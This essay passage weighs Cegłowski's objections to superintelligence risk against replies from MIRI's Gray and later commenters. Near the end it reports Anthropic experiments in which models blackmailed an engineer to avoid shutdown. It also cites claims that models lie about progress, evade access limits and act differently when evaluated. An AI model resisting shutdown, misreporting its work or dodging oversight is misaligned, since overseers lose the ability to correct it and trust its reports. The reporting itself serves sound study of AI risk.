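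ACCount37, who expects self-improvement to work, conceded that nobody has a stable recipe for it yet. AI already helps to develop AI, this commenter wrote, but each round of improvement is long and needs plenty of human input. To bet against self-improvement is to bet that nobody will ever shorten the rounds and take the people out of them. The human share matters a great deal for speed. Suppose that people must do seven-eighths of the work on a new model and that this takes as long as ever. An AI that did the remaining eighth instantly would speed up the whole by only about 14%. (The gain could be much larger if people only had to steer, because steering a change may take minutes where writing it took days.)

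If ACCount37 describes the work correctly, the brain-surgery objection looks weaker than it did in 2016, because AI now helps build better AI. Cegłowski's doubts about speed have held up better, since each round of improvement is long and involves a lot of human input, whereas Gray believed a doubling in weeks was possible. But Bostrom's explosion begins when the machine no longer needs human help, so slow progress before that point is only weak evidence about what would happen afterwards.

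### The secure webcam

Another of Cegłowski's objections, which he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism, is that people can't build anything right, not even a secure webcam. Ethereum was an attempt to turn contract law into software, and somebody immediately used a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars from it. Even code that experts have audited and used for years can contain crippling errors. He asks how anybody could write a moral fixed point that survives thousands of rounds of an AI redesigning itself, when the people who worry about AI say there will be only one chance.

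socalgal2 dismissed this as no argument against superintelligence, and said much the same about the cats, the emus, the complex motives and the roommate. The complaint is that a machine may be hard to control, or a clever mind may be idle or unhappy, without this giving anybody a reason to think that superintelligence won't happen. For most of the list this is unfair. Cegłowski introduces his objections as arguments against superintelligence "as a risk to humanity", so he is free to suppose that the machine will exist and argue that it would be lazy or ineffective.

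The complaint is right about Slavic pessimism, and socalgal2 could have gone further. The objection contradicts none of the six premises. Cegłowski is attacking the remedy, and if the premises are true and the remedy is hopeless, people have more to fear. Human incompetence is a better reason to expect an unsafe AI than to expect none, because software can have serious flaws and still do its job, as an insecure webcam still takes pictures. Cegłowski therefore couldn't easily turn the pessimism into reassurance by saying that engineers who can't make a secure webcam won't manage a superintelligence either, or that the machine would botch its own redesign.

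Gray accepts the pessimism and treats it as a reason not to attempt any plan that depends on solving ethics or getting everything right the first time. He would rather give advanced systems limited tasks, make them accept correction, and find ways to measure and reduce their side effects. This plan requires much less than perfection, but somebody still has to carry it out. ToValueFunfetti's list of AI's faults in 2026 says that the models lie about their progress, get around access restrictions and change their behaviour when they notice that somebody is evaluating them. Faults like these are a particular problem for Gray's plan, because people can't correct mistakes that the system hides.

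## The argument from the people who believe it

Gray's answers about cats and paperclips don't settle Cegłowski's other argument, which is about the people who fear superintelligence. In the Idle Words text, he calls their belief a form of religion with one clever change. Believers imagine building something functionally identical to God instead of starting with a belief in God, so even committed atheists can reason their way to the comforts of faith. As he describes it, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how carefully its programmers worked. The believers think the fate of the world depends on acting now, and they need money to do it.

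Believers also see four ways to live forever. A kind AI could keep bodies young with medical nanotechnology. It could scan brains, even frozen ones, and run them on a computer. It could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories. And if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

Cegłowski doesn't set the argument out formally, but it has four steps:

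1. Belief in AI risk closely resembles a religion.
2. Beliefs of that kind are usually false.
3. Intelligence is no protection against them. Very clever people may be easier to convert, and they are better at converting others.
4. A listener should therefore distrust the belief, even without being able to refute it.

Cegłowski spends most of his time on the first step and makes the second mostly through his example of the UFO visitors in robes. Gray, replying for MIRI, gives a fuller version. He writes that people have a long tradition of expecting the world to be transformed soon, and that most of them were wrong and behaved self-destructively. The last step is the strangest, because people normally think they should accept an argument if they can't find anything wrong with it.

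### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Cegłowski's defence of that step is epistemic learned helplessness. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the term describes somebody who knows that he can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field, and so stops trying. Scott Alexander drew this lesson from reading crank histories that all convinced him, though they couldn't all be true. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit.

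Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why this matters. Suppose a listener puts the odds of a strange claim at 1 to 99 and then hears a convincing argument for it. To get the new odds, the listener multiplies the old ones by the probability of hearing so convincing an argument if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing one if it is false. If that ratio is 10, the odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If a clever advocate could be equally convincing either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Alexander concludes that in such a case he should ignore the argument and keep his original opinion.

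Alexander puts two limits on this advice. He follows it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and mostly trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He also defers to experts, such as professors of archaeology on the ancient world. Cegłowski drops both limits. He was talking to programmers about software, and he didn't tell them which experts to believe instead. The second omission is a problem for him because some experts disagreed with him. MIRI's reply lists ten researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, as evidence that concern about AI looks respectable from outside. Ten names aren't enough to show what the whole field thought, but anybody following Alexander's advice in full would have needed to find out.

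Alexander also lists some ideas that even the smartest people he knows can't refute but don't live by. One is Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, which Cegłowski mocks too. Superintelligence is not on the list. Alexander is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, since only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

### Choosing what to compare it with

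A commenter on LessWrong conceded much of Cegłowski's argument, writing that the resemblance to religion is real evidence against AI risk and that a person with little time could reasonably stop there. But the commenter argued that closer study can outweigh this evidence. If the resemblance cuts the odds that the belief is true to a third, an argument that multiplies them by 30 more than makes up for it. The commenter had looked into the subject, including the criticism, and still took the risk seriously. They also wrote that, unlike most apocalyptic beliefs, this one appealed to thoughtful people who try to correct their mistakes.

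Cegłowski would treat smart people's belief in the danger of superintelligence as a reason to doubt it, since his talk presents it as an idea that "eats smart people." Settling the matter would require knowing whether careful, clever people adopt strange beliefs more often when the beliefs are true, and neither side offers any figures on this.

The reference class, the group of past cases with which one compares a new claim, has a similar problem. Past cases are a good guide if the new one shares whatever made them fail. Doomsday sects have typically relied on revelation or the word of a leader. Their record is a good guide if people fear AI only because Bostrom or Yudkowsky told them to, but a much poorer one if they have reasons to do with computers, however alike the two groups sound. Gray makes the point with medicine, which promises to heal the sick just as religion does but differs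 in its arguments and results.

The person making the comparison chooses the reference class, usually with an opinion already formed. Superintelligence looks hopeless when it is grouped with the predictions of apocalyptic sects. Gray prefers to compare it with four earlier upheavals listed by the economist Robin Hanson: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, agriculture and industry. The automation of thought looks like a plausible fifth. Predictions of human extinction have always failed, but that record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true.

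Another commenter on LessWrong used the opening of Cegłowski's talk against him, pointing out that the Los Alamos physicists calculated whether a bomb might set fire to the air, rather than just mocking the idea, because all life was at stake. Cegłowski has a partial answer, since the physicists understood the relevant laws and nobody has equivalent laws for minds. But smaudet, in the June 2026 thread on the Idle Words talk, thought this made things worse, because nobody has such numbers for AI. The lack of a calculation is a reason to be unsure about the risk, but it doesn't show that there is a margin of safety.

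Gray's main objection is that good arguments should replace judgments about the people making them. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, he writes, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that basis would have lost money. Betting well required looking at the physics and engineering. He agrees that it is some evidence against a claim if its supporters seem like cranks, but says this matters much less once you have heard their arguments. Similarly, when a neighbour says it is raining, his reputation for honesty matters only until you look out of the window.

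He also complains that people can use the outside view against any unusual claim, true or false. Suppose the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody could ever have credibly said that, so anyone taking the outside view would have rejected it. The method will miss anything that happens for the first time, a flaw Gray considers tolerable where experiments are cheap but fatal elsewhere.

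The Wright brothers are a favourable example, though, because we now know they succeeded. Someone who bet against every would-be aviator would have won nearly every bet. Gray's rule also works only for people who can judge the arguments, while Alexander's is for people who can't. A programmer with a free evening may be right to dismiss Bostrom's book, but a foundation deciding whether to fund research can hire people to judge the arguments.

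### Gods, clever fools and Pascal's wager

In the 2026 thread, the user stared defended the religious comparison. He wrote that people commonly imagine human-level AI as the Abrahamic God, all-knowing, all-powerful, immortal and ready to judge us for our deeds. He thought this was especially tempting for people raised in the West. He expected the reality to be messier and closer to biology, and said that even an extremely smart being could be fragile.

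tim333 answered that he had heard talk of God only from sceptics making fun of believers. Most people who expect such an AI, he thought, imagine something like a chess computer that has learned to do other kinds of thinking, and "a souped up chess computer isn't God". He is right that the danger doesn't require a god. A machine would need only to be better than people at the things that decide a conflict. But Cegłowski didn't invent the hopes of immortality. He mentions Ray Kurzweil, a Google employee who believes he will never die. The comparison with religion therefore fits the hopes for AI better than the fears.

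One religious commenter, CGMthrowaway, wrote that no machine could ever have a soul or replace humanity, but that superintelligence was possible, perhaps inevitable, and threatened extinction in the way a natural disaster does. Because he already believes in God, it is hard to accuse him of using AI as a substitute.

The commenter api supported Cegłowski's third step, that intelligence is no protection. He distinguished ordinary stupidity from being "smart-dumb", or using a high IQ to rationalize an absurd idea. His examples were a very intelligent man who denied the moon landings and the people who once feared that tiny self-copying machines, or "grey goo", would eat the Earth. These examples are weak evidence about AI, because clever people whose strange beliefs turn out to be true soon stop looking like fools and are no longer counted as examples.

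andai tried to avoid the whole question with a bet. If the fear is baseless, the worst result is that people were too careful with AI, but if it is justified and they do nothing, everyone may die. OkayPhysicist called this Pascal's wager in modern dress. Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence makes faith a good bet, because the stakes are infinite. Anybody who accepts that reasoning about AI, OkayPhysicist wrote, should accept the original as well and become a monk.

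Whether the accusation is fair depends on the size of the chance, which andai didn't give. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify very little, while a one-in-a-hundred chance amounts to 80 million, which is serious without any philosophical trick. The trick Cegłowski complains about, multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, depends on the trillions of future people whom Bostrom also counts. So anyone who wants to dismiss the risk as a Pascalian wager must first show that it is tiny, which means returning to the arguments about machines.

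andai was also too quick to treat caution as nearly free. The same bet can recommend drastic action. Cegłowski says that some people in his industry, expecting a superintelligence to take over the world, use this to justify trying to take it over first.

### Whether the belief does harm

That complaint is part of a second argument, which Cegłowski mixes with the first. The second argument is that belief in AI risk is bad for the people who have it and for everyone around them, which could be true even if the risk were real.

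Cegłowski begins with the believers' grandiosity. Bostrom compares the happiness of one future life to a teardrop of joy, and says that all the tears together could refill the oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. Cegłowski calls this a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. If the stakes are that high, he argues, malaria, war and global warming hardly count. He had heard similar reasoning under communism, when the promise of a perfected world was used to explain why everything was always broken. He said that in California, where he now lived, a rich industry was doing nothing for the poor around it.

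Gray replies that there have been pivotal times before, so people should be able to believe they are living in one if the evidence is good enough. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the stakes are too large to be real. But it doesn't address the neglect of California's poor, who would be just as neglected if Bostrom's numbers were right.

Cegłowski thinks the most harmful effect of believing in superintelligence is "AI cosplay", in which believers act like the machine they imagine. Bostrom lists six skills that a machine would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Cegłowski says that believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the list themselves. His favourite example is Altman, who had teams reinventing cities in 2016 and, according to Cegłowski, was secretly working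 to swing that year's election. Cegłowski had also seen rationalists call people they thought ineffective "non player characters", a term for background figures in video games. He compares the believers to children in a tent who are frightened by their own shadows.

One man is a small sample, and ambitious executives who have never heard of Bostrom also plan, manipulate people and make money. Gray agrees that treating people as pawns is dangerous, but doubts that people interested in AI safety do it more than other programmers. He adds that the budget for nuclear security should not depend on the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb. Cegłowski could accept this defence of the research without withdrawing anything he said about Altman.

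By 2026 the complaint had taken another form. ctoth defended AI executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warn about the technology while building it, arguing that others would build it anyway. aidenn0 replied that such people were doing their best to speed it up, leaving less time to work out what to do. mbgerring blamed the enormous spending on data centers on a few very rich people driven by an ideology, and thought the money should go to clean energy. aidenn0's complaint makes sense only if AI is dangerous, and mbgerring thinks that fear is paranoia, but both could agree with Cegłowski that the believers' behaviour does harm.

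Cegłowski's wording makes these questions harder to keep apart. He says he is arguing against "Bostrom-style superintelligence", but then uses "AI risk" and "AI alarmism" as if they meant the same thing. This is why cjcole complained about being lumped in with Bostrom's believers. cjcole was worried about millions of unsupervised people having AI systems that could design and test thousands of infectious agents and order the ingredients online. That scenario involves nothing superhuman in Bostrom's sense and is closer to Cegłowski's own concern about how people can use AI to exploit one another, so the two may disagree less than the talk suggests.

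### String theory and the blackmail experiments

Cegłowski also calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment with current technology. He says this lets people climb into "crystal palaces of thought" and pull the ladder up behind them. Gray conceded in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem. MIRI's partial remedy, which did not involve experiments, was to state ideas precisely enough for critics to find the errors on a whiteboard, as mathematicians do.

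Researchers at Anthropic have now tested AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which the AI advised people on their own dilemmas, worked as well as direct training on 28 times as much text.

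The blackmail seems to fit Bostrom's prediction that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep existing. In one sample, a model reasoned that shutting it down would end its ability to pursue its assigned goal. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect a less alarming cause, that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem. Cegłowski had ended his attack on AI cosplay by calling for better science fiction, though he meant it for people to read.

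These experiments used present models, and their relevance to a superintelligence is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning a superintelligence remains an unsolved problem and that their methods may not keep working as models improve. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the original test was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario built for that purpose can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

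In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) revived a more careful version of Cegłowski's charge. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, so their motives can be questioned too. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They object that the book's theory predicts what a future superintelligence will do but nothing testable about earlier systems, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable". They call the method "more theology than science" because it uses parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings. They ask what observation would change the believers' minds, which is a better question than Cegłowski's about what kind of person believes this.

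They are less convincing on the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the blackmail as a sign that AIs develop alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail is very human and so points the other way. If so, present systems can provide evidence against the theory after all. Barnett and colleagues also argue that friendly behaviour should count as evidence of friendly motives, just as nobody assumes that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

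The Anthropic experiments give some reason for caution about that comparison. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. An AI can therefore behave well in the situations its developers have checked and worse elsewhere, without scheming. Nobody has tested the part of the argument about what a system would do once it was powerful enough to defeat attempts to correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems gradually before then, as they have with other technologies, but nobody can test that prediction in advance either.
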